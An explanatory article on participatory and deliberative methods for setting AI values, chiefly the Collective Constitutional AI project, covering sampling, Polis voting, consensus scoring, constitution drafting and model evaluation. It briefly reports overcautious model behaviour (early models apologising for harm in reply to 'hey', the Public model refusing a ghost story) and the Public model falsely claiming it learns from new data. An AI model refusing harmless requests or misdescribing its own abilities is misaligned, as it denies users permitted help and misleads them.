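# Participatory and Deliberative Methods for Deciding AI Values

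## What a public-input pipeline is and the choices it involves

In participatory and deliberative methods for deciding AI values, AI developers or researchers ask people outside the company how an AI system should behave, then turn the answers into rules or training signals. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Its developer then trains it to favour some kinds of reply, such as refusing certain requests or referring a distressed user to a helpline. The company's staff and the workers it pays to compare replies usually choose which kinds to favour.

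Researchers can partly measure whose values a model ends up expressing. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 respondents in 30 countries. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the closer a model's answer is to a person's on the same scale. The models came closer to people with more education and more money, and closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians. These gaps were modest, at about 0.09 between the two countries and about 0.04 between the respondents who felt most and least comfortable on their household income. The models differed more from one another, with average scores from 0.58 to 0.75, although the two highest scorers also tended to pick the middle option, which is never very far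 from anybody's answer. Survey answers are weak evidence of how a model handles a conversation, but they show a consistent tilt towards better-off people that no public chose.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) starts from the same problem, that a developer who tunes a model to people's preferences has to decide whose preferences to use. The project was the first full example of training a model on rules from the public, and it went through most of the steps below.

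### The stages

A public-input pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns contributions from people outside a developer into rules or training signals for an AI system. A full pipeline has eight stages.

1. Map the stakeholders: list who uses the system, who feels its effects and who has power over it, and decide whom to involve and in what role.
2. Recruit participants.
3. Elicit their input, as statements, votes, rankings or written reasons.
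4. Have them discuss the question with one another.
5. Select principles, meaning general statements in ordinary language of how the system should behave.
6. Translate the principles into a form that a training method or a rulebook can use.
7. Train a model on the result, or revise the rulebook.
8. Evaluate the model and the process.

Some projects skip the discussion and others stop before the training. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) counts a project as participatory AI only if it documents a way for affected people or frontline workers to influence decisions about the system. A chatbot that helps a town run a consultation does not qualify unless people also had a say in decisions about the chatbot.

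Even routine stages, such as rewording public statements for use in training, involve judgement. Huang and colleagues translated "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful", which lost little of the meaning. A principle such as "the chatbot should get help to a person in danger" would be harder to translate, because choosing between two written replies cannot send an ambulance. That would require a new product feature, which a pipeline that ends in model training cannot add.

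### Whom to involve: the case of a mental-health chatbot

Take a general-purpose chatbot that many people use for emotional support. A first stakeholder map might look like this.

| Group | What is at stake | Power over the chatbot | Possible role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday users | Useful replies, privacy | Can complain or leave | Survey respondents, panel members |
| People in crisis | Their safety | Very little, least of all during the crisis | Paid co-designers, once they are well enough |
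| Families | A relative's safety; they may learn of the conversations too late | Lawsuits, publicity | Panel members, above all on rules about alerts |
| Clinicians and crisis-line workers | Patients who arrive with a chatbot's advice, or never arrive | Professional standing | Drafters and evaluators |
| Non-users | Friends who rely on the chatbot, pressure on health services | Votes, regulation | Seats in a sample of the whole population |
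| The developer | Revenue, liability, reputation | Trains and releases the model | Organiser, with or without a duty to obey the result |

The developer cannot tell from the map how to weigh these groups. One common answer is that everyone should count equally. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT. Of more than 800 million weekly users, about 0.15 per cent, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a developer drew 1,000 weekly users at random, each with the same chance of selection, it should expect one or two people from that group, and more than a fifth of such draws would include none. The figure covers one week, so more of the 1,000 will have had a crisis at some other time. If "everyone" means users, the draw also leaves out non-users.

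A developer that gives priority to those most affected would look for people who have lived with depression or suicidal thoughts, and for bereaved families. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o and studied how people with lived experience of depression judged it. They did this because rapid deployment often overlooks what such people need, including crisis support. In *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, a Hong Kong project, people living with depression shaped a chatbot together with a clinical reference group. They valued, among other things, the balance between privacy and safety monitoring.

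Choosing participants for their expertise points to clinicians instead, and OpenAI took this approach in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a network of more than 90 physicians in 30 countries who would give input and help evaluate models. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. Some kinds of expertise get less attention, though. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, found that nurses and allied professionals were under-represented in the development and evaluation of such tools. Crisis-line volunteers are also easy to miss. To get their view, Greaves and Colucci interviewed 13 people in the UK for *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives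 on AI in suicide prevention* (2025).

The choice matters because these groups may well write different rules. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, most of the applied psychology students surveyed would not recommend chatbots for mental health, while the general sample was more inclined to. The researchers suspect that the students' education leads them to value professional support. A professional might therefore favour a quick referral to a helpline. One young interviewee in *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* did not find the automatic "call this number" reply to a worrying survey answer helpful. One interview can't show what young people in general think, but a panel of clinicians might never hear this complaint.

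### Drawing the sample

A quota sample matches a population's proportions on traits the organisers choose, such as age and region. It is the usual tool for counting everyone equally because survey companies can assemble one quickly. The sample may still differ from the population on other traits. For example, it may have the right number of women over sixty but far too many people who enjoy answering questions about AI.

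In a purposive sample, organisers recruit people for a particular experience or identity and do not claim to represent the population. This suits projects that seek the people most affected by an issue or most expert in it. The sample then depends heavily on who supplies the names. In *Mental health issues, risks and barriers to care for Bangladeshi children*, researchers chose people with lived experience, relatives and local officials from names that the aid organisation ADD International Bangladesh and its collaborators supplied, so people unknown to those organisations could not be chosen.

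Sortition means choosing the members of a deciding or advisory body by lottery, often with demographic balancing. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, some of them volunteer, and a second lottery picks the panel from the volunteers under quotas, for instance 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. The organisers need quotas because some groups, such as college graduates, are more likely to accept the invitation.

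Quotas make volunteers' chances of selection less equal. Suppose graduates make up half of a population but 80 of 100 volunteers, and the panel has 20 seats. Reserving ten seats for each group gives a graduate a one-in-eight chance and a non-graduate a one-in-two chance. Many overlapping quotas can make the chances much more unequal. In one case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so a plain lottery would have given each of them a 6.4 per cent chance. The selection software then in use gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03 per cent. Flanigan and colleagues' method first raises the lowest chance as far as the quotas allow, and it gave everyone in that pool at least a 2.6 per cent chance. Neither procedure gives any chance to people who didn't respond to the invitation.

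### Counting views, or giving people a chance to change them

Once organisers have recruited participants, they can aggregate their existing views or ask them to deliberate. Aggregation combines many people's judgements into one result by a stated rule, such as a majority vote. Deliberation is discussion in which participants receive information, exchange reasons and may change their views. Huang and colleagues trace aggregation to social choice theory and deliberation to deliberative theory, two rival schools of democratic thought.

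The case for deliberation is that people often answer surveys without knowing what they could have asked for. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), an article about American anti-poverty and urban programmes, describes repeated surveys in which poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of them did not know their options, and they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that a free health insurance plan was possible. Discussion can also correct the organisers. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that those stores also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and both sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead, which a ballot on consumer education would not have produced.

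The same could happen with a rule that the chatbot should alert a relative whenever a user mentions suicide. Sixty per cent might vote for it in a survey, and aggregation would record a majority. In a discussion, someone might say that the rule would have stopped them from confiding in the chatbot, and the group might settle on letting users name a trusted contact beforehand.

However, discussion is slow and reaches fewer people, and a confident speaker or a clumsy moderator can sway it. A vote can include thousands of people and gives each the same weight. Some methods combine features of both. In a "wiki-survey", participants write statements for one another to vote on, so they can introduce new ideas without meeting.

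Neither approach settles a question permanently. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, assume in their mathematical model that people's values change and that AI assistants influence them. If an assistant pulls users towards its stored picture of them with a fixed strength, the simulated users can adapt too slowly to a changing society. This result comes from a simulation, not from real people, but it is a reason to ask the public more than once.

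### How the answers reach the model

The most common way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The language model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any reply, with chosen replies scoring higher than rejected ones. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

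A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices. If reply A scores d points more than reply B, the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent.

People in this procedure express their values only implicitly, through thousands of separate choices. Stanczak and colleagues point out that the resulting scores reflect what people care about only in the situations that designers or annotators supplied. Training can also reinforce the wrong feature, such as length instead of helpfulness.

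Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, uses a written set of principles, called a constitution, to train a model. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. In the first, the model revises its draft replies using excerpts from the constitution, and the developer trains it on the revised versions. The second is reinforcement learning as before, except that an AI model, instead of human judges, compares the replies according to the constitution. Developers can also combine human and AI comparisons. Huang and colleagues, for example, kept human choices as the signal for helpfulness.

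A constitution is attractive for public input because people can read it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a clear set of principles is much easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. This seems right, but a constitution may require a chatbot both to protect life and to respect privacy, leaving it unclear what the chatbot should do about the worried relative. Huang and colleagues did not ask their participants to rank conflicting principles, and left such trade-offs to the model.

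A developer can also use public input to revise its written rules for how its models should behave, without immediately training a model. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec.

### Arnstein's ladder

The developer may still ignore the result, even if the sample and the discussion are good. Arnstein's article remains the usual reference on this point because it ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the outcome. Her ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, where officials stage participation to "educate" or "cure" the participants. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she groups as tokenism. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

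Arnstein writes that consultation alone does not assure citizens that anyone will take their ideas into account. Under placation, citizens may advise, but powerholders keep the right to decide. Under partnership, neither side can change the ground rules alone. For example, residents of a poor district in Philadelphia won five of eleven seats on the committee that planned its renewal, and no plan could go to the city council until their organisation had reviewed it and negotiated away any differences. In New Haven, an example of delegated power, residents held eleven of twenty-one seats and controlled $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant.

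On this scale, a company that publishes its chatbot's crisis rules is informing people. A survey of users is consultation, and an expert council whose advice the company may decline is placation. Partnership would require something like a joint board that must consent before the rules change. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many AI initiatives labeled participatory, including user surveys and one-off consultations, in the tokenistic middle of the scale.

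Arnstein conceded that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither citizens nor powerholders are a single bloc. The second point is important for the chatbot because handing control to users could leave families with no say. The top rung is also not always the right target, and *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) relays the view that a complete transfer of ownership need not be the ultimate goal. Beltoft and colleagues more modestly ask the designers of a process to state which rung it occupies and why.

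### Representation, compliance and authority

A pipeline has to be judged separately on whether its result represents the people it is supposed to represent, whether the model follows that result, and whether the process had the authority to decide. OpenAI's 65 to 80 per cent improvement, for example, was in how well ChatGPT complied with behaviour the company wanted. It does not show whether users or families would have wanted the same behaviour, or who was entitled to choose it.

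Claims of representation are easy to overstate. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) insist that anyone making such a claim specify whose preferences define success. They show why with a hypothetical example of two equally large groups, one in which 80 per cent prefer option A and one in which 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall average of 50 per cent but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

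Compliance is hard to measure for a different reason. Someone has to decide what counts as a reply consistent with a general principle. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of compliance. They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions and looked for differences in behaviour that matched the differences in the text.

The test of authority comes mainly from legal writing. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) grants that Anthropic drafts its principles thoughtfully but denies that this confers democratic authority. It argues that no democratic body has the power to determine the principles, and calls this gap the "political community deficit". *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes to fill the gap with rules that a public adopts openly, publishes with reasons and can amend through public procedures. It says that an AI constitution may otherwise "read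 as ceremony".

Requiring prior authority leads to a regress. Beltoft and colleagues observe that whoever designs the participatory procedure makes value choices, such as who takes part and how to resolve disagreement, before any participant could authorise them. Founders of political constitutions faced the same difficulty. Formal authority also does not guarantee representation. Arnstein quotes a reply to the claim that elected city councils already speak for their communities: the Bedford-Stuyvesant district of New York, with 450,000 residents, got its first member of Congress in 1968, and only after a lawsuit.

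## Collective Constitutional AI: a thousand Americans choose rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation that works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They turned the rules with the broadest support into a constitution and trained a model on it. They trained a second model in the same way on the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The researchers named the project Collective Constitutional AI and published their judgement calls along with the results, so outsiders can see where those choices shaped the rules attributed to the public.

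### The sample and the screening questions

The researchers considered advertising on social media, inviting people from their own networks, or starting with groups such as Black in AI and asking members to bring in others. Huang and colleagues explain in an October 2023 post that a representative sample of US adults seemed a reasonable and manageable first step. The survey company PureSpectrum recruited people to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. This quota sample had no quota for education. It also had none for race, because the researchers depended on the company's demographic tools.

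Two screening questions then narrowed the sample. In trial runs, many people had submitted text that was off-topic or made no sense, so the researchers asked people what they had discussed with friends and family in the past month and what news they had read in the past four months. They invited only those who ticked generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, both times. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample too much, because a March 2023 survey had found that 58 per cent of Americans knew of ChatGPT. However, people who knew of ChatGPT but had not read or talked about it lately could not take part. The sample therefore represents Americans who were following the subject in 2023, a smaller group than American adults.

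The text of the paper gives the number of participants as 1,002, but the two opinion groups in one of its figures have 708 and 386 members, or 1,094 in total. Huang and colleagues explain in the October post that the figure shows the raw data, before they removed invalid participants and comments. The reported average of 34 votes per person doesn't match the total of 38,252 votes, which works out to 38 per person with 1,002 participants and 35 with 1,094. Dividing by 1,127, the number of statements submitted, does give 34, so the reported average may be votes per statement.

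### Proposing rules and voting on them

Participants used Polis, an open-source tool for running wiki-surveys (described in Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). A participant sees one short statement at a time and votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants can add statements but cannot reply to one another, which makes it harder to take the conversation off topic.

The best-known use of Polis was a 2015 consultation in Taiwan on whether Uber should operate there. Participants split into groups for and against Uber, but both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. The participants wrote the statements themselves, so the organisers did not need to guess this point of agreement beforehand.

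The Polis process was closer to aggregation with an open agenda than to deliberation, since participants could not respond to one another's reasons. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project nonetheless called it online deliberation. Huang and colleagues themselves suggest that discussion among participants could yield a more reflective result.

The team nearly chose a different tool, All Our Ideas, but dropped its prototype shortly before the launch. In All Our Ideas, people see two statements and pick the one they prefer. Small and colleagues acknowledge that this ranks ideas by priority better than Polis does. Using Polis, the researchers learned which rules people liked but very little about which they cared about most.

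Participants read in the instructions that they could finish after voting on 40 rules, and that the researchers would use the rules to direct a chatbot's behaviour. Before adding a statement, participants had to vote on at least 30, or on all those available if there were fewer. This reduced duplicates and nonsense because people saw what others had already proposed.

The researchers also wrote 21 "seed statements" to give the first participants something to vote on. In trials without them, people were confused about what to propose. Some seeds were uncontroversial ("The AI should not say racist or sexist things"). Others were deliberate opposites, such as one that put the common good over individual rights and another that put individual liberty over collective welfare. Seven came from principles in Anthropic's own constitution.

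Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made a material difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. The final text suggests more influence, because at least nine of the 21 seeds survive in the public's constitution, some almost word for word and others merged with similar statements from participants. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. Small and colleagues also warn that early statements on Polis tend to collect more votes. Participants did endorse these nine rules, so the researchers didn't impose them, but they did write about an eighth of the public's constitution.

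### What moderation removed

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated them alone, using criteria fixed in advance. It removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Where it could, it rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. For example, it changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

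Moderators also removed proposals that a constitution could not carry out. They cut "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. They also cut a request that the AI use the most up-to-date database and a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using the AI. Huang and colleagues concede that reasonable people could disagree with some of these decisions.

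There was a good technical reason to exclude such statements, but doing so meant participants could decide only how the chatbot should word its replies, not what the product should be able to do or who should have access to it. Organisers who want to learn what people would like from a company could keep a separate list of the excluded proposals and send it to the product's designers.

### How votes become opinion groups

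Polis groups people who voted alike, without using their age, income or any other trait. The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An "agree" counts as +1, a "disagree" as −1 and a "pass" as 0.

Most of the table is empty because no participant votes on every statement. The 38,252 votes fill at most 14 per cent of the 275,550 cells (1,002 participants by 275 statements). The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and drops anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.

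It then applies principal components analysis, a standard method for summarising a table with many columns. The method finds the weighted combination of statements on which participants differ most, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, on which they differ next most. Each participant's two scores place them on a flat map, where people who voted alike end up close together.

The filled-in averages pull people who cast few votes towards the centre of the map. To correct for this, the software multiplies each participant's position by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements that person voted on. For someone who voted on 40 of 275 statements, the factor is about 2.6.

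Finally, the software groups participants with a method called k-means. It places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated clusters, which was two in the Anthropic project.

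This procedure always returns at least two groups, so it will divide even a population that agrees about nearly everything. The map also leaves out much of the variation in the votes. In the Uber consultation, the two combinations captured 22 and 6.2 per cent of that variation, so roughly 72 per cent of it played no part in drawing the groups.

### Multiplying agreement across groups

The researchers ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus, a score built into Polis. To compute it, the software first estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with the statement:

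(1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted)

The added 1 and 2 keep small numbers from producing extreme estimates. If 8 of 10 voters in a group agree, the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75, instead of 0.80. If nobody has voted yet, it is one half. A "pass" counts as a vote, so a voter who is unsure and passes lowers the estimate as much as one who disagrees.

The score is the product of these estimates over all the groups:

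group-aware consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2) × …

The score can be read as the probability that people drawn at random, one from each group, would all agree with the statement. It is 1 only if everybody agrees and 0 if at least one group rejects the statement entirely. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates protects a dissenting minority, because high agreement in one group cannot make up for very low agreement in another.

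The effective cutoff for entering the constitution was 0.723. A statement with 90 per cent agreement in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 and is narrowly excluded, while one with 85.1 per cent agreement in both groups scores 0.724 and is included. If the 90 per cent agreement is in the larger group, which has 708 members, the excluded statement has about 86.5 per cent support overall, more than the included one. The rule can therefore favour even support across the groups over somewhat higher total support. It also ignores group size, so each member of the smaller group, which has 386 members, counts for almost twice as much as a member of the larger one.

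The number of groups matters as well, since each additional group multiplies the score by another number below 1.

| Number of groups | Score with 90% agreement in every group | Agreement needed in every group to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 92.2% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 93.7% |

The same 90 per cent agreement passes the 0.723 cutoff with two or three groups but fails with four. In this project, more groups would also have lowered the cutoff, because the researchers took the highest-ranked statements until they had enough. But the meaning of a 0.723 score depends on the number of groups, so using it as a fixed standard in a consultation with four groups would set a much stricter test. Other selection rules treat disagreement differently (see "How selection rules and training objectives weigh disagreement").

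Chance also affected the ranking. Each statement received at most 139 votes on average, roughly 90 from one group and 49 from the other. By a rough calculation, a score near the cutoff therefore has a standard error of about 0.05. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were near the cutoff, and another thousand participants might have moved some of them across it.

Participants agreed with one another more than their division into opinion groups might suggest. Scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64. Huang and colleagues also computed a polarisation index, which is 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. The index is 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees. The median was 0.25, about the value for a statement that 80 per cent agreed with, 5 per cent disagreed with and 15 per cent passed on. The researchers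 take this as a sign that public participation could transcend partisan divides, though the level of agreement also depends on how contentious the statements were.

### Why the list stopped at 95 ideas

The votes ranked the statements but did not determine how many to keep. Huang and colleagues decided to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, which they call the Standard constitution. It has 58 principles, some with several ideas in them, and the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas. Two people then independently split the public's statements into distinct ideas too, and the researchers went down the public's ranking until they had 95, which put the cutoff at 0.723.

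They did this because they did not know how the training method would behave with a constitution of a very different length and density, and they wanted the two models to be comparable. They could instead have kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight in training. Either choice is defensible, but the one they made meant that how much agreement a public rule needed depended on the length of a company document.

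Three people then merged similar statements, first working alone and then settling their differences by consensus. For example, they combined statements against racist or sexist remarks, against encouraging racism, and against discrimination by race or sexual preference into one principle. The resulting Public constitution had 75 principles.

Merging changes how much an idea counts, because the AI grader in Constitutional AI compares two replies according to a principle, and an idea that appears in five principles can influence more comparisons than an idea that appears in one. The researchers did not want a rule to gain weight merely because several people had proposed it without seeing one another's versions. But repetition may also show that many people care about an idea. Huang and colleagues admit that keeping duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that they are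 not sure they made the right trade-off. The Standard constitution kept its own repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless".

In the last step, the researchers reworded each rule as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that…". This can turn a prohibition into a comparison. For example, "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity" became an instruction to choose the reply least likely to provide information without that confidence. If both replies are overconfident, the grader still has to pick one, and training then reinforces that reply. The researchers considered keeping the public's wording and asking for the reply "most consistent" with it, but decided against this because it departed from a style they knew worked.

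### What the two constitutions contain

About half of the concepts in the Public constitution also appear in the Standard one. This figure is approximate because Huang and colleagues tagged each principle by hand with a one- or two-word summary and compared the tags. Some of the overlap was there from the start because some of the seed statements came from Anthropic's text.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints both constitutions. The public's version has more on objectivity and presenting all sides of a question. It also has a principle on being "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities", which has no close equivalent in the Standard constitution. More than half of the public's principles encourage something good, such as friendliness or creativity, while the Standard constitution is more often about avoiding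 something bad.

The Standard constitution draws on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, among other sources, and reflects a developer's worries. It has four principles on not offending people from non-Western or poorer societies and separate ones on medical, legal and financial advice. More than a dozen concern whether an AI system appears to want power, survival or an identity of its own. Participants in the public process could vote on some of the same concerns. The seed statements included respect for non-Western perspectives and a rule against posing as a professional adviser, but neither is in the Public constitution.

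Some of the public's principles are so vague that a grader could hardly apply them. For example, the model should give the reply that is "most worthwhile", "most acceptable" or "more convenient", and the one with "the least jealousy towards humans". A professional drafter would have cut or clarified these. The researchers kept them because they wanted to edit as little as possible.

### Training two models that differ in one text

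The researchers trained a Public model and a Standard model, each about the size of Claude Instant, Anthropic's smaller commercial model at the time. Both had the same initial training, human feedback on helpfulness, training prompts, number of steps and random seeds. Only the constitution differed, so any difference in behaviour should come from it. The researchers also tested Claude Instant 1.2, mainly to check that the training had worked. It has product features that the other two lack, so comparisons with it are less controlled.

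The experiment isolates the effect of replacing one whole constitution with another. It cannot show which of the 75 principles caused a difference, or whether the difference arose because members of the public chose them. The two constitutions also differ in length, repetition and tone, and a developer who wrote in the same positive style might have obtained a similar model. Only one model was trained on each constitution, so the experiment does not measure how much two models trained on the same text would vary by chance.

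Training both models on the same prompts probably made them more alike. The model replies to a fixed set of prompts and a grader compares the replies, but the set the researchers used did not suit some of the public's principles. A rule on accessibility, for example, has little effect if hardly any prompts involve accessibility. Huang and colleagues call their choice of prompts "likely a mistake", which they noticed too late to correct.

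The researchers also had to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness by hand. Early versions of both models answered the greeting "hey" with an apology for previous harmful responses. The training data contained too much about harmlessness, so the researchers reduced the weight of that data until human evaluators found the balance better. No participant voted on that setting, although it did more to make the models usable than most of the principles could have. The researchers doubt that they could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors.

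### Ability, bias and political opinions

Changing the constitution had no visible effect on ability. Scores were almost the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and language understanding, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
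| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used BBQ, a test that asks questions about people while leaving out the information needed to answer. A question might describe a disabled and a non-disabled colleague who were both at a meeting, then ask which one struggled with the work. The right answer is that the information given is not enough to know. A model that names the disabled colleague is relying on a stereotype.

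The Public model had lower bias scores than the Standard model in all nine categories, which included age, religion and nationality. The improvement was especially large for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain the result for disability. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. In their October post, they described the overall difference as clear but small.

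OpinionQA compares a model's answers to questions from American opinion surveys with the answers of different groups. Both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives, and the new constitution did not measurably change that tilt. Surprisingly, the Public model was less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the Standard model was, by 2 to 3 percentage points.

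The Public model probably scored lower on resemblance to survey respondents because it declined to give an opinion more often, as one might expect after training on principles about impartiality. Survey respondents seldom refuse to answer, so the model lost points for doing what the public asked. People who have plenty of opinions may still want a chatbot that doesn't share its own, and a measure of whose opinions a model shares does not capture that preference.

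### Reading the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings

For the ratings, paid American workers talked to two models at once and chose the reply they preferred at each turn, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players, and set Claude Instant 1.2's score at zero.

The two models were indistinguishable on helpfulness. On the other measure, the Standard model scored 22 and the Public model 0, but the paper labels this measure inconsistently. The results table calls it "Harmfulness", which would make the Standard model the worse one. The text calls it "harmlessness", then says people found the Standard model "slightly more helpful", although that sentence is not about helpfulness.

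The Standard model probably scored as slightly more harmless. Raters chose the replies they preferred, so a higher score should mean better replies, and the paper twice calls the measure harmlessness. "Helpful" is therefore probably a slip for "harmless". On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53 per cent of comparisons, a small edge that the paper calls only just statistically significant.

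Shorter accounts leave out the edge. In a policy memo of December 2023, Huang and colleagues report that people found the two models equally helpful and harmless. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* lists the lower bias and equivalent performance and adds, "We'd call this a success!" The project did succeed in showing that a developer can train a working model on rules from the public. But none of these tests measures whether the model's actual behaviour is consistent with the public's preferences, which was the harder goal the researchers had set.

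### Does the model follow its constitution?

Two of the researchers wrote prompts designed to bring out differences between the constitutions, and the models' replies often differed in the expected direction. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model said it had no view. The Public model also said yes when asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, while the Standard model declined to advise. The Public model's answers fit the public's preference for facts and for encouraging good behaviour.

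Some of the examples show the method working less well. The Public constitution includes a principle favouring replies that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the Public model whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and said that it got smarter with more data. The Standard model said, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new experience. The Public model's reply follows one principle at the expense of several others about honesty.

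In another test, the researchers quoted the principle about giving information only with high confidence and asked each model whether it agreed. They count the Public model's reply as agreement because it began by endorsing accurate and well-evidenced information. But the full reply, which they print in an appendix, also warned that withholding information because of low confidence "could limit transparency", which is an argument against the principle. The principle also began as one of the researchers' own seed statements. Even full agreement would show only that a model can endorse a rule, which is easier than following it.

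Later work offers better ways to test this. *Reflect* (2026) has an AI judge rate how well replies conform to each principle of a constitution, with examples to calibrate the judge. It treats conformity as separate from whether people like the replies. The same approach would have given the Public and Standard models 75 scores each, one for every principle the public chose.

*C3AI* (2025) trained models on Anthropic's 58 principles and had a judge model compare their replies with a baseline model's on each principle. The trained models won more than 55 per cent of the time on safety principles phrased as things to avoid, but less than 35 per cent of the time on positive, abstract principles such as benefiting humanity, so training had apparently made them worse than the baseline on those. The trained models were not Anthropic's, and the judge, Llama-3-8B, was fairly small. Still, most of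 the Public constitution consists of positive principles, many of them abstract, so if the pattern holds, the public mostly wrote the kind of rule that models have the most trouble following.

### Agreement in general, conflict in particular

The Public constitution does not rank its principles. One principle favours the reply that "least invades privacy", and another favours the reply least likely to let a person come to harm through inaction. These two can conflict. Huang and colleagues write that such trade-offs will need much more human input.

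The selection rule contributed to this gap. The two seeds about the common good and individual liberty came closest to addressing which value should take priority, but they split the opinion groups and scored too low to enter. Statements that name only a good thing get high scores much more easily, since hardly anyone opposes honesty or kindness in itself. Selecting for agreement therefore tends to exclude statements about what to give up.

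*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a related doubt about Constitutional AI in general. It argues that most people will agree that an AI should "respect autonomy", but that their agreement may not express a considered value. The wording could matter too, since people may respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". The Uber consultation offers some support for this, as the group opposed to Uber disagreed that taxi drivers had bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve.

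Developers could check for both problems fairly easily. They could put the same rule to people in two wordings and see whether the votes match, and they could have people choose between two rules in a concrete case. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour so they can see what an abstract principle means in practice. For example, the Public model refused to tell a ghost story, and someone who votes for "least scary" may not have had ghost stories in mind.

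### What reached Claude

Anthropic used the Public model for research and did not replace Claude's constitution with the public's. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, released with Claude 3 in March 2024, reports one addition from the project: a principle that Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic credits this principle with lowering stereotype bias. Most of the other principles were the ones Anthropic had published in May 2023. Anthropic replaced the list with a new constitution in January 2026.

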